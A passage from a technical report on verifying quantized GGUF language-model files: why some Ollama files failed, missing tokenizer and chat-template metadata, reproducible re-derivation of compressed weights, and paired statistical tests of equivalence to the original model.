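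| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, Q3_K_M | 0 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, Q3_K_L | 0 | 8 (nearest level available) |
| Phi-3.5-mini, Q2_K | 0 | 6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, two-bit and three-bit versions | At or near 0 | 0 and 3 |

The four-bit version of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B worked normally. A user who tried it and then switched to a smaller version to save memory would have had no reason to expect the smaller one to fail completely.

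The failure would not always have been obvious either. Some of the files produced repeated fragments or text that ran to the length limit, but others produced a fluent restatement of the problem and no solution. Patodiya tried to identify the five Qwen and Phi files from statistics of their output, such as repetition and length. The best rule with few false alarms caught three of them and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the other files. The remaining two had statistics much like those of working models.

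### Why correctly made files failed

To check the files for damage, Patodiya rebuilt five of the seven from the original weights, and each rebuild matched the published file exactly. The matches rule out damage during upload and later tampering, but not unsuitable settings or a fault in the quantizer, because a rebuild would repeat both.

Patodiya then changed one setting and made Qwen2.5-Coder-3B again at Q2_K, this time with an importance matrix:

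| Model at Q2_K | Importance matrix | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | No | 0 of 164 tasks |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Yes | 106 to 113 of 164 tasks |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | No | Still works |

The first two rows have the same original weights and label. Calibration raised the score from zero to between 65% and 69%, so the missing matrix accounts for the failure. This fits with how coarse the format is. A two-bit code has only four possible values, so the location of the large errors matters a great deal.

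The third row shows that leaving out the matrix does not always break a model. The 1.5B model, from the same family, kept working after the same uncalibrated recipe, even though it is half the size and smaller models usually tolerate compression less well. Nobody could have predicted from the label, the settings or the number of weights which of the two would fail. The comparison does not explain why the 3B model is so sensitive. The problem may not be limited to the coding version, since Patodiya cites a llama.cpp discussion from March 2025 that reports gibberish from the general-purpose Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct at Q2_K.

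The first version of the study explained the failures differently. It classed the Qwen and Phi files as defective and said the four Qwen failures were consistent with "one bad conversion batch". In each case, another publisher's file of the same model, at the same or the nearest level, worked on the same software, so the study concluded that something had gone wrong when Ollama's file was made. It did not class the two Llama files as defective, because other publishers' versions also failed.

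That argument assumed that two files with the same label had gone through the same process. A Q2_K label does not show whether anyone used an importance matrix, so the comparison could not distinguish a faulty conversion from a correct one done without calibration, but the rebuilds could. If Ollama had responded to the first version by converting the models again with the same settings, it would have published the same broken files. The correction also changed the count from five defective files to seven non-functional ones, because the new count does not depend on who or what was at fault.

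The 2.3% figure is the failure rate for one library, not for GGUF files in general. The tasks tested only Python programming, so a file that had lost some other ability could have passed. The study excluded files above 8 GB and models not meant for code. It has a single author, and one of the seven failures was the known broken file that Patodiya had used to design the screen. The comparison with and without a matrix is stronger evidence than the percentage because it does not depend on which files were in the sample.

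### Testing a file before publication

Patodiya proposes that registries run a short test like this one before they publish a compressed model. The 15 tasks took between 12 seconds and 7 minutes per file on an ordinary graphics card. The median was 30 seconds, which costs about one cent at cloud prices. Patodiya also released the test as a tool called quantcheck, so deployers do not have to wait for registries.

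The screen would have stopped all seven files, but this is weak evidence that it works, since Patodiya used the screen to find them. To look for failures it had missed, Patodiya ran 49 other tasks on ten files that had passed. Each file solved between 22% and 59% of the tasks, so none was completely broken. With only ten files, though, the true miss rate could still be as high as 27.8% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval).

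A registry would also need something to compare the scores with. If it had rejected every file that solved fewer than nine tasks, it would have turned away 50 of the 305, including some whose models were weak before compression. The score of a high-precision version of the same model is a better reference, though the registry would have to run that version too.

Another option is to change the default so that Q2_K and Q3_K require an importance matrix. That would have prevented the Qwen failure at Q2_K, but it would also stop people from making files that work without a matrix, such as the 1.5B model. A short test is a better way to judge such files because it measures the result, but it only detects a model that has largely stopped working. Detecting a smaller loss of quality requires a proper comparison with the original.

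Deployers should run the test on the hardware they will use. Patodiya's first version also covered 22 popular files from Hugging Face, and 20 worked. The other two were versions of deepseek-coder-6.7B published by TheBloke. With the same prompt format and Ollama version, they solved 5 and 6 of the 15 tasks on an NVIDIA card but 13 and 15 on an Apple laptop. Patodiya did not establish the cause.

### Missing tokenizer information

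The screen is also poor at finding faults in how text is split into tokens. Most current tokenizers first split text into pieces such as words, numbers and punctuation marks, then divide those pieces into tokens. The rule for the first split, called the pre-tokenizer, must match the one used in training. Suppose a model was trained on numbers split into single digits, so that 2026 became 2, 0, 2, 6. If the program running the model keeps 2026 as a single piece, the model may receive the tokens 20 and 26, a combination that rarely or never appeared in its training. It will still answer, but it may be worse at arithmetic.

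In April 2024 a llama.cpp maintainer discovered that the program had been using the wrong rule "in almost all cases" for models with this kind of tokenizer. The fix added a field to GGUF files that names the right rule, but it could not repair files already published. Within days a user reported that models in Ollama's library appeared to have the problem.

More than two years later, Patodiya found 26 files in the Ollama library with no pre-tokenizer type. Without this field, the program falls back on a general rule that may not suit the model. Only seven of the 305 files were non-functional, so at least 19 of the 26 could still write some code. Their answers may still be worse than they should be, and passing 15 easy tasks would not reveal that. A deployer can quickly check for the field and, if it is missing, look for a newer conversion.

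### Missing and mismatched chat templates

A file can also lack a chat template, as both of TheBloke's deepseek-coder files did. Ollama then sends the user's text to the model with no markers to show where the question ends and the answer should begin. When Patodiya tested the two files this way on the NVIDIA card, 87% and 94% of the answers ran to the length limit, and the files solved 22 and 16 of the 164 tasks. Supplying a template did not fix the files on that card, but with it they worked well on the Apple laptop. A deployer whose model gives answers that run to the length limit should check the template first, but fixing it may not be enough.

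Even when a file contains the right template, the program may use a different one. By default, llama.cpp applies the template stored in the file, according to *What Is the Right Way to Configure GGUF Models?*, a discussion on Hugging Face's forum from May 2026. The post also cites a warning from Hugging Face that using a format other than the one used in training usually makes a model much worse without causing an error. When Hugging Face serves a file to Ollama, it matches the stored template to one from a list of common templates. *Ollama model registry provides wrong chat template*, a forum thread from June 2026, describes a case in which the selected template differed from the stored one. One participant concluded that the quantization was probably fine and that the fault was in the template Hugging Face had generated for Ollama. These are users' accounts rather than controlled tests,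 but they show why two people can get different behaviour from the same download.

Someone could also edit a template to include instructions that the user never sees. In *Trust at Inference Time*, a survey for the software company Splunk, Hodgkinson looked for signs of this on Hugging Face. In January 2026 the site listed 156,838 GGUF models, with about 219,000 files from more than 2,500 accounts. Templates are near the start of a GGUF file, so his program could download roughly the first 20 MB of each file instead of several gigabytes.

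Nearly all the models had a template. After removing duplicates, Hodgkinson had roughly 50 left, few enough to inspect individually, and he found none that was malicious. He also compared the templates inside the files with those shown on the repositories' pages, since a hidden instruction would appear as a difference. The differences he found were mostly matters of style or changes to suit another program.

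Hodgkinson's survey is good evidence that malicious templates were not common on Hugging Face in early 2026, but it is little evidence that the templates were correct. He read the templates without running the models, so an ordinary template attached to the wrong model would have looked harmless. The forum discussion from May suggests a sensible order for checking: the template stored in the file, then the developer's documentation, then the template that the running program reports. If the running program's template differs from the developer's, the deployer should correct it before blaming the quantizer for poor answers.

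## Checking that a compressed file came from the released weights

The most direct way to show that a compressed file came from its stated source weights is re-derivation, which means repeating the compression and checking that the result matches bit for bit, as Patodiya did with five of the Ollama files. In their October 2026 preprint, Liu and Tsai report that none of 198 popular GGUF repositories recorded enough information for an outsider to do this. But when they supplied two missing details for a handful of files, most of them matched exactly. Better records would therefore solve much of the problem, at least for newly made files.

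### Reproducible software builds

The method comes from ordinary software, which users usually download as machine code. Reading a program's source code does not tell them whether the publisher built the program from it. If the build is reproducible, anyone can compile the same source in the same environment and get an identical file. A match shows that the publisher added nothing after compiling, though a compromised compiler like Thompson's would put the same alteration into both copies.

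Debian, a widely used version of Linux, has worked on this for more than a decade. Its continuous tests build each package twice in deliberately different environments and compare the results. Liu and Tsai put the 2026 rate of matching builds at about 96.9% for Debian's bookworm release on ordinary x86 processors. A newer service, reproduce.debian.net, tries to rebuild the packages that Debian distributes, according to Reproducible Builds (2026), the project that runs it. Its results are closer to what a user wants to know. In 2025 van Baal-Ilić reported on Debian's news feed that the rate for the next release, trixie, had passed 95%. Users can install a small program that looks up the status of every package on their own machine.

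Debian now enforces the practice too. In May 2026, *Re: bits from the release team* (Gevers, 2026) explained that the project's software had begun to block new packages that nobody could reproduce and existing packages that had stopped being reproducible. Maintainers can ask for an exception. The rule applies to the development of Debian 14, according to *In a Big Move to Linux Security, Debian Makes Reproducible Builds Mandatory* (Rudra, 2026).

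Many differences between two builds of a program are harmless, such as the time of compilation or the name of a folder. *Bug#1113813* (Reinholdtsen, 2026), a discussion of Debian's llama.cpp package, points to a difference in the text of a manual page. Developers can remove such differences without affecting the program. They can also record the build environment so that others can recreate it. Debian does this in files based on a 2014 design (Levsen, 2026, *Reproducing Debian in the real world*). Developers can record the environment for quantized models too, but they can't remove every difference, because two honest runs of a quantizer can produce different weights.

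### What a checker needs

To repeat a quantization, a checker needs five inputs:

| Input | Where to look for it | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The publisher's 16-bit GGUF file, or the developer's checkpoint and the converter version used | There is nothing to compress |
| Recipe | The list of number formats in the compressed file's header | Some parts of the model come out in the wrong format |
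| Importance matrix | The publisher's repository | The quantizer rounds many weights differently |
| Build environment | The model card, for the tool version; usually nowhere for the compiler and its settings | Scales and codes differ slightly |
| Packaged metadata (tokenizer, chat template, descriptive fields) | The publisher's 16-bit file, or a fresh conversion of the checkpoint | The files differ even if the weights match |

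The checker first records a hash of each input, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the data changes. The checker then compiles the stated version of the quantizer with the stated settings and runs it on the 16-bit file with the same recipe and matrix. Finally, the checker hashes the output and compares the hash with that of the published file.

Comparing whole-file hashes is simple but can mislead. llama.cpp's quantizer writes the importance matrix's file path on the user's disk into the output file, so two people can produce the same weights but get different file hashes. Liu and Tsai avoided this by hashing each tensor (a named block of weights, such as one layer's attention values) separately, which also shows which parts of a model differ. The metadata then needs its own comparison, because an altered chat template would not change any tensor's hash.

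The checker can take the recipe from the file under test because the recipe only determines how finely the quantizer rounds each tensor. If a publisher has altered the weights, rounding the original weights to the same formats will give a result that differs from the file. The checker should still read the recipe, because a file that stores important tensors at unusually low precision could match exactly and work badly.

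The publisher's 16-bit file also needs checking, since re-deriving the quantized file from it doesn't check the earlier conversion. Liu and Tsai tested that step for one repository, bartowski's version of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. They converted Alibaba's checkpoint twice with the converter version the publisher had named, and both results matched the published 16-bit file exactly. A newer converter produced the same weights but different metadata. Conversion may therefore be easier to verify than quantization, though one repository is not much evidence.

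### What popular repositories record

To see how often these inputs are available, Liu and Tsai took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. Two had no GGUF weights, which left 198 repositories from 61 publishers. They examined one file from each, preferably the Q4_K_M version, and downloaded only the first 8 to 16 MB, which contains the header. They then looked for the source weights, the importance matrix, the quantizer's version and any record of the build environment.

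| What was available | Repositories, out of 198 |
|---|---|
| Everything the check required | 0 |
| Source weights and calibration data, counting weights in the repository of the named base model | 148 |
| The same, counting only repositories with their own full-precision GGUF file | 111 |
| The llama.cpp release, named on the model card | 19 |
| A compiler, processor type or fused-arithmetic setting for the quantizer | 0 |

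The zero in the top row reflects the format more than carelessness by publishers, because GGUF has no standard field for the tool version or the build environment. Publishers could have put these details on their model cards, so Liu and Tsai also searched all 198 cards. Nineteen cards named a release, and 18 of those used one of two publishers' standard templates, so changing a few popular templates could improve the records of many models at once. Sixty cards mentioned hardware such as Apple processors, but only for running the model. One card gave some of the build settings.

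The figure of 148 is probably too high. For a fine-tuned model, the named base model can be the parent it was tuned from rather than the model the publisher compressed. Liu and Tsai also assumed that a file with no record of an importance matrix had been made without one, although llama.cpp has an option to omit that record.

If the record of the build environment is missing, a checker may still be able to reproduce the file by guessing the environment and trying it. The checker can accept the result if the hashes match, because an accidental match is practically impossible. The risk is in misreading a mismatch, which gives no evidence about whether the publisher was honest.

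### A trial on published files

Liu and Tsai then tried to re-derive files from four of the 198 repositories, all published by bartowski. These were favourable cases, because bartowski discloses more than most publishers. One repository held files for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, made with the older release b3772. The other three held files for the 0.8B, 2B and 4B versions of Qwen3.5, made with b9222. They tested a Q4_K_M file and a Q8_0 file (eight bits per weight) from each repository.

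They first used only the information on the card and the standard preset for each label. They then added the exact recipe and, on arm64 processors (the type in recent Apple computers), turned off a compiler setting that lets the processor combine two arithmetic operations. The x86 version already kept these operations separate.

| Files | Matched with card only | Matched with recipe, x86 | Matched with recipe and setting, arm64 |
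|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, Q4_K_M | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3.5, Q8_0 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Q4_K_M | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Q8_0 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Total | 1 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

The recipe made the most difference. The publisher had departed from the Q4_K_M preset for the Qwen3.5 models, keeping some tensors at 32 bits and storing others at five, six or eight bits. As a result, between 75 and 100 tensors in each model were in a different format from the preset's. Liu and Tsai also tried to reproduce all 23 compressed versions of the 0.8B model. They reproduced none with the card alone, but all 23 on x86 with the recipes.

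They found the same pattern in a model from another developer, IBM's Granite 4.2 3B, which bartowski had quantized with a newer release. Using the card alone, they reproduced 263 of the 363 tensors in the Q4_K_M file, and adding the recipe let them reproduce all 363. But all of these files came from one publisher, and others may use tools or settings that are harder to recreate.

The two Q8_0 files that failed on arm64 each had one mismatched tensor, but its restored weights were the same. The tensor contained blocks in which every weight was zero. The quantizer sets the scale of such a block to zero, so any code restores to zero, and the two types of processor stored different codes. Comparing hashes will therefore show a mismatch even though the models are numerically identical. Recording the processor type, or making the quantizer always store the same code for zero blocks, would prevent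 this.

No rebuild of the 7B model's Q4_K_M file matched the published one. Release b3772 compiled its quantizing code for the processor in the machine that built it, so the result could depend on which instructions that processor had. Liu and Tsai tried six combinations of compiler, processor and setting, and the best reproduced 170 of the 339 tensors. Four rebuilds of a smaller model from the same release gave three different sets of weights, none of which matched the published one. These mismatches do not suggest that the publisher did anything wrong, but they do mean that nobody can currently confirm that these files came from the stated weights.

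llama.cpp has an option that helps with this problem. In January 2025 the project approved a change by a contributor to openSUSE, another version of Linux. The change, bmwiedemann (2025), in *Avoid -march=native when reproducible build is wanted*, turns off processor-specific compilation when the person building the program asks for a reproducible build. In the release used for Qwen3.5, the quantizing code was already portable by default.

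### How a compiler setting changes the weights

The compiler setting in the trial controls how the processor multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third. A processor can multiply, round, add and round again. Many processors can also do a fused multiply-add, which keeps the exact product and rounds only once, after the addition. The fused version is slightly more accurate, and its result can differ from the two-step result in the last digit.

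llama.cpp's quantizer does a great deal of this arithmetic when it totals the rounding error for each candidate scale. If two scales are nearly tied, a difference in the last digit can decide which one it keeps.

Suppose that a computer keeps only two significant digits and has to compress a block with two weights, 0.077 and 0.439. It compares the scales 0.100 and 0.096 by their total squared error:

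| | Scale 0.100 | Scale 0.096 |
|---|---|---|
| Codes | 1 and 4 | 1 and 5 |
| Restored weights | 0.100 and 0.400 | 0.096 and 0.480 |
| First squared error, rounded | 0.00053 | 0.00036 |
| Second squared error, exact | 0.001521 | 0.001681 |
| Second squared error, rounded | 0.0015 | 0.0017 |
| Total if the computer rounds before adding | 0.0020 | 0.0021 |
| Total with fused multiply-add | 0.0021 | 0.0020 |

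A computer that rounds before adding gets the smaller total at a scale of 0.100 and stores the codes 1 and 4. A computer that fuses the operations gets the smaller total at 0.096 and stores 1 and 5. The second weight, originally 0.439, becomes 0.400 in the first file and 0.480 in the second. The first weight has the same code in both files but becomes 0.100 in one and 0.096 in the other because the scales differ. Neither file is wrong, since the exact totals (0.002050 and 0.002042) are almost equal.

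A real quantizer uses numbers with about seven significant digits and a more elaborate search, so the result of that search changes much less often. In a Q4_K_M version of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the setting changed 0.22% of the restored weights, most of them by far less than the distance between two neighbouring codes. But a hash comparison fails if even one bit differs.

Liu and Tsai confirmed this cause, which a llama.cpp contributor had already reported, by compressing the same 16-bit file on an Apple computer and a Linux computer. They used the same llama.cpp release on both and no importance matrix. Repeated runs of the same build on the same computer always gave identical files. Between the two computers, the Q4_K_M, Q5_K_M and IQ4_XS files differed, while the Q8_0 files, which need no search for a scale, matched. When the researchers turned off fused arithmetic on both computers, all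 four pairs matched.

The metadata was identical, and only the weights differed. The bytes that store scales were the most likely to differ, as the explanation predicts. On the Apple computer, the share of bytes that changed with the setting rose with model size, from the 1.5B model to the 7B to the 14B.

### The cost of a reproducible quantizer

Turning off fused arithmetic appears to reduce quality very little. Liu and Tsai measured a perplexity of 10.750 for the Q4_K_M file made with the setting off and 10.744 for the default file. The increase is 0.006, or 0.06%, with a standard error of 0.005, so it may be due to chance. They tested only one 1.5B model on one collection of text. Still, there is little reason to expect a large loss elsewhere, because the two builds differ mainly where two scales are about equally good.

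Pull request 25353, from July 2026, would make this the default in llama.cpp. Liu and Tsai recommend that the project accept it, but it was still open in September 2026. The project has also announced a major new version (ggml-org, *llama.cpp v1.0.0*, 2026). Anyone who quantizes models with it should check the build settings rather than assume that it includes the change. Publishers can already compile the quantizer with the setting off and say so on their model cards.

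The contributor who opened the pull request also maintains ggufpacker, a tool that packages the inputs of a quantization so that others can repeat it. According to Liu and Tsai, the tool automatically pins the recipe and the compiler setting, and it publishes signed statements that different machines produced identical files. It works best for new files. For files that predate the fix, its developer reports exact results for Q8_0, but most k-quants need an extra file of corrections and do not qualify for a signed statement.

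Even with fused arithmetic off, the publisher needs to record the llama.cpp release and the setting. Liu and Tsai established that the outputs agree for a few releases, number formats and machines, but another compiler might introduce a difference they did not see. Deployers who want to verify a file should look for a publisher who shares the 16-bit file and the matrix and names the release and the setting.

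### Why the importance matrix has to come from the publisher

Naming the calibration text may not be enough to let others reproduce a publisher's importance matrix exactly. Liu and Tsai tried to recompute the matrix for the 0.8B Qwen3.5 model, using the full-precision file, the text linked on the model card and the stated llama.cpp release. Their matrix had the right structure, with 186 entries that each covered the right number of tokens, but none of the entries exactly matched the published values.

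The two matrices typically differed by only about 0.0055%. But when Liu and Tsai quantized the model with their own matrix, 141 of its 335 tensors differed from those in the publisher's file, even though every other input was right. With the publisher's matrix, the same procedure reproduced the whole file.

Turning off fused arithmetic did not help on the Apple computer, probably because the calibration tool adds up a very large number of values. Processors split up long sums in different ways, and the order of addition affects the rounding. For example, a computer that keeps two significant digits gets 1.0 if it adds 0.04 to 1.0 twice, rounding each time. If it adds the two small numbers together first, the total is 1.08, which rounds to 1.1. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces variation in language models' answers to the same rounding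 effect.

The results from Liu and Tsai's two computers also differed from each other by about 0.0022%, and neither matched the published values. The publisher presumably used hardware or software that Liu and Tsai did not test, possibly a graphics card. Publishers can address this by sharing the matrix file along with its hash.

A checker who can't reproduce the compressed file should rule out ordinary causes before suspecting the publisher. If the two headers list different number formats, the recipe is wrong. If the formats agree but many tensors differ, the checker should confirm that the matrix is the publisher's own file, then rebuild the quantizer with fused arithmetic off, then try another type of processor. A mismatch is evidence of alteration only if the checker has the publisher's exact inputs and either the same build environment or a setting that makes the environment irrelevant.

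### Checking only a sample of the file

Checking a random sample of a large model takes less time and disk space than re-deriving all of it. A sample is likely to reveal that someone has replaced the whole model, but it can easily miss a change to a small part.

llama.cpp's k-quants store weights in blocks of 256, so a model with 7 billion weights has about 27 million blocks. Suppose that 100 of them are altered. The chance that one randomly chosen block is unaltered is 1 − 100/27,000,000. If a checker re-derives *k* blocks, the chance of missing every altered one is approximately

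e^(−100*k* / 27,000,000).

For a 95% chance of detection, the probability of a miss has to be 0.05. The exponent must then be about −3, so *k* is 3 × 270,000, or about 810,000 blocks.

The number of blocks the checker must sample is roughly proportional to the total number of blocks divided by the number of altered ones. With 10,000 altered blocks, the checker would need to sample only about 8,100. If only one block is altered, the checker must sample 95% of the file to have a 95% chance of finding it.

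A sample of 810,000 blocks is only 3% of the model, but the checker also needs proof that each sampled block belongs to the published file, which Liu and Tsai estimate at up to 0.65 GB of data. The checker must also authenticate the original weights. If the developer has published only a single hash for the whole set, this means downloading all of them, about 14 GB for this model. The checker could then repeat the whole quantization, which would reveal even a single change.

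Not every user has to run this check. If the correct output is unique, one honest person with the right inputs can detect an altered file and warn everyone else, much as Debian's rebuilders do for its packages.

### Why a close match is not enough

When an exact match isn't possible, a checker could accept small differences and investigate only large ones. Liu and Tsai tested this approach by comparing honest rebuilds with files they had altered. The changes from honest rebuilds were usually much smaller. A typical altered weight changed about 20 times as much as a typical weight affected by fused arithmetic, so the two are often easy to tell apart.

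The tolerance is hard to set because the number of weights that moved noticeably in honest rebuilds varied by up to ten times between environments. A checker who does not know the publisher's environment has to allow for the largest variation. In a 1.5B model, someone could then alter nearly 0.2% of the four-bit weights, or about 2 million, without exceeding the limit. If the checker knew the environment but could not recreate it, the number fell to about 200,000.

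These figures are for small changes spread evenly through a model. Liu and Tsai also made a much more selective change, which altered the model's next word on two of three test prompts while staying within every tolerance they had set. The demonstration was narrow and did not produce a generally harmful model, but it shows that a tolerance-based comparison cannot replace an exact match for detecting deliberate tampering.

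Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) describes the Model Provenance Kit, which estimates whether two models share an origin by comparing their architecture, tokenizers and patterns in their weights. It relies partly on patterns that survive further training, so it can help a company identify an undocumented model. But a tool that recognises a retrained model is also likely to recognise one that someone has tampered with, so a match doesn't show that the weights are unaltered.

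### What an exact match leaves open

An exact match shows that a file is the output of a particular program on particular inputs. The check will therefore pass a faithful compression of untrustworthy weights, or one made with a maliciously chosen importance matrix.

A rebuild repeats the effects of any bug or hidden alteration in the quantizer. Compiling a separate copy of the quantizer from its published source guards against a compromised copy, but not against a fault in the source. A file can also match its rebuild and still not work, as was the case for five of the broken files in the Ollama library.

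The evidence is limited to llama.cpp, which quantizes on the CPU even when it runs models on a graphics card. Liu and Tsai did not test quantizers that run on a graphics card, such as GPTQ, AWQ and bitsandbytes. These quantizers may give different results on different hardware, and the fix for llama.cpp might not help. The only practical evidence of where their files came from may be a record, signed by trusted hardware, of which program ran on which inputs.

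## Testing that the compressed model behaves like the original

Even when a compressed file matches its rebuild, the model's behaviour needs a separate test. Individual answers can change a lot while the average benchmark score stays similar, so testers need more than the before-and-after averages that publishers usually offer. A better test is to give both models the same questions, compare their answers one by one, and check whether the overall difference is smaller than a limit chosen in advance.

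### Why similar averages are not enough

Compression makes some correct answers wrong and some wrong answers correct, as in Rane's tests of image classifiers, and these changes partly cancel out in average accuracy. Churn counts both kinds of change by measuring the share of test items that only one of the two models, original or compressed, gets right.

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gives an example with two 4-bit versions of Qwen2.5-7B, one made with the quantizer GPTQ and the other with AWQ. Both answered the same 1,000 school maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark.

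| Result | Share of problems |
|---|---|
| GPTQ version correct | 74.28% |
| AWQ version correct | 73.70% |
| Only the GPTQ version correct | 9.12% |
| Only the AWQ version correct | 8.54% |
| Churn (the two rows above added together) | 17.66% |

The averages differ by only 0.58 points, but on more than a sixth of the problems, one version was right and the other was wrong. The two versions gave different answers on 28.7% of problems, a higher share because it includes problems where both were wrong in different ways. These figures combine five runs with different calibration samples, and which quantizer scored higher depended on the sample. This was the most extreme of the eight cases in the experiment, but the higher-scoring quantizer also changed with the sample in four of the others.

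To see how common this is, Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals from published results. The models had between 1.3 billion and 405 billion weights. Median churn was 12.0%, about five times the median net change in accuracy of 2.2 points. In the typical individual comparison, the ratio was a little under four. In 145 comparisons the two models had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. In the most extreme of these, on a test of 198 questions, compression changed 34 answers from right to wrong and 34 from wrong to right.

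Compression now disturbs models less than it used to. Most of the comparisons involved community quantizations of models from around 2023, and their median churn was 13.7%. In 309 comparisons of newer releases from one vendor, it was 4.8%. But the net change in accuracy shrank almost as much, so accuracy alone still understates the disturbance by about the same factor. These figures come from results that people chose to publish, not from a random sample of compressed models.

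Some churn occurs without any compression, so churn alone does not prove damage. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) points out that one model can give different answers on different hardware, in different software, or when a server processes a request alongside different ones. Even very light compression changes many answers. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compared three small chat models with their 8-bit versions. For 3% to 10% of prompts, an automatic judge reached different verdicts on whether the two versions' replies were harmful, although the overall rate of harmful replies did not change significantly. A tester can likewise use an 8-bit version as a reference for how much churn to expect from a change that should hardly matter.

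### How to test for equivalence

A test that finds no difference between the models does not show that they are equivalent, because the test may be too small to detect a difference. Treating such a result as proof of equivalence is a common mistake.

Tests for a difference are still useful for detecting damage. Kübler and colleagues recommend a version of McNemar's test, which looks only at the items on which the models disagree. If compression did no net harm, each model should be right on about half of them. In one case, the researchers attributed a 0.79-point drop in Llama 3.1 8B's score to real degradation, because the probability of such a result by chance alone was less than 1 in 50,000. The test is sensitive because it compares the models' answers question by question, whereas treating the two averages as independent would have overestimated the uncertainty.

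Showing equivalence takes a different procedure. Singh's reporting standard leads to these steps:

1. Declare an equivalence margin before running anything. This is the largest difference in score that would not matter for the intended use, such as two percentage points.
2. Run both models on the same items, with the same prompts, settings and scoring rules.
3. Report the churn as well as the net change in accuracy.
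4. Apply two one-sided tests at the declared margin, and state how many items the test needed and how many it used.
5. Release the result for every item, so that others can repeat the analysis.

Step 2 is easy to get wrong. Singh found that changing the rule for extracting the final answer from a model's text raised its GSM8K accuracy from 23.2% to 56.6%, even though the text was identical. If a publisher tested the original with one rule and the compressed model with another, the difference in scoring could easily outweigh the effect of compression. Singh also found public leaderboard entries in which the original and the compressed model had answered different sets of questions.

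The two tests in step 4 cover the two ways in which the models could differ. One tries to rule out that the compressed model is worse by the margin or more, and the other that it is better by the margin or more. The models count as equivalent only if both tests succeed, each with a 5% risk of error. In practice, this means that the 90% confidence interval for the net change must lie entirely inside the margin. The interval is approximately

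net change ± 1.645 × √(churn / number of items).

The table applies this to two invented tests with a margin of two points:

| | 600 items | 3,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| Only the original correct | 32 | 160 |
| Only the compressed model correct | 28 | 140 |
| Churn | 10% | 10% |
| Net change | −0.67 points | −0.67 points |
| 90% interval | −2.8 to +1.5 | −1.6 to +0.3 |
| Equivalent within two points? | Not shown | Yes |

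McNemar's test would find no significant difference in either column. Only the larger test shows equivalence within two points, because the smaller one cannot rule out a greater loss. Even the larger test would not show equivalence within one point.

The procedure works for any benchmark that marks each answer right or wrong. Summaries, translations and ratings on a scale need a version based on how much the score for each item varies, and Singh did not test one.

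### How many test items are needed

A tester can estimate the required number of items, *n*, from the churn, *d*, and the margin, *m*:

n = ((1.645 + 0.842)² × d) / m²

The value 1.645 comes from the 5% risk of error in each test, and 0.842 comes from the target of 80% power, which is an 80% chance that a test succeeds when it should. The formula also assumes that the models have the same true accuracy.

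For the GPTQ and AWQ versions of Qwen2.5-7B, *d* is 0.1766 and *m* is 0.02. With slightly more precise constants (1.6449 and 0.8416), the required sample is 6.1827 × 0.1766 / 0.0004, or 2,730 items after rounding up. The test used 1,000 items, which is too few to support a claim of equivalence within two points, but that does not mean the versions differ by more than two points.

The 80% applies to each of the two tests separately. When the models are truly equal, each test has a 20% chance of failing, so the chance of passing both is about 60%. Replacing 0.842 with 1.282 raises that chance to 80% and increases the requirement in this example to about 3,780 items.

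A real difference between the models raises the required number of items further. If one model is truly one point worse and the margin is two points, only one point of room remains. The required number is inversely proportional to the square of that distance, so it rises to about 10,900 items. Singh's figures are therefore minimum sizes for planning, and a test that meets them can still fail.

Benchmarks need very different numbers of items because their typical churn differs:

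| Benchmark | Typical churn | Items needed for a two-point margin, by Singh's formula |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA, difficult science questions | 4.8% | 749 |
| GSM8K, school maths problems | 7.7% | 1,184 |
| MMLU, questions from many academic subjects | 14.0% | 2,164 |

GPQA is harder than MMLU but needs about a third as many items. Narrowing the margin on MMLU from two points to one raises the requirement from 2,164 items to 8,656. Treating the two runs as independent would needlessly raise the two-point requirement to 7,727.

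Testers can save time by leaving out questions that both models will almost certainly get right or wrong. Kübler and colleagues removed nearly half of a harder version of MMLU this way and kept most of the items whose results changed. This works well for detecting damage, but for an equivalence test the tester also has to adjust the margin, because the same number of changed answers is a larger share of a shorter test.

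If a large enough test is unaffordable, the tester can declare a wider margin before starting or report the interval without claiming equivalence.

### What published equivalence claims report

Singh's August 2026 preprint also includes an audit of published claims that a compressed model performs as well as its original. The claims came from papers on compression methods, official model cards, and documentation from makers of software that runs models. Of 17 candidates, 16 met the audit's rules.

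| What the source provided | Claims, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| An equivalence margin declared in advance | 0 |
| Per-item results for the tasks behind the claim | 0 |
| Per-item results for other tasks only | 3 |
| Only words such as "negligible", with no number attached to the claim | 10 |
| Too little information, or the wrong kind of score, for the audit's calculation | 5 |

In the six claims with a number, the number was a result the publisher had measured, such as the percentage of the original score the compressed model kept. A measured result can't serve as a margin, because a publisher who sees the result first can call almost any difference small.

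Singh audited the evidence for the claims, not their truth, and does not call any of them false. Most of the tests seem to have been reasonably large. Of the 11 claims with enough information to check, 10 were tested on enough items for a two-point margin by Singh's formula. The other, from the paper that introduced GPTQ, was tested on 1,838 items, against an estimated requirement of 2,010. That shortfall is uncertain because Singh found no reported churn for that test and estimated it from similar models.

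The more serious problem is therefore the missing per-item results. Without them, nobody outside the publisher can calculate churn or run the paired tests, however large the original evaluation was. The files would usually be only a few megabytes. The sample is small, though, and Singh did not select it to represent the field.

### Refusals and harmful answers

General benchmarks mostly measure ability, but a deployer also needs to know whether the compressed model still refuses the requests the original refused. Studies from 2025 and 2026 disagree about how often compression changes this.

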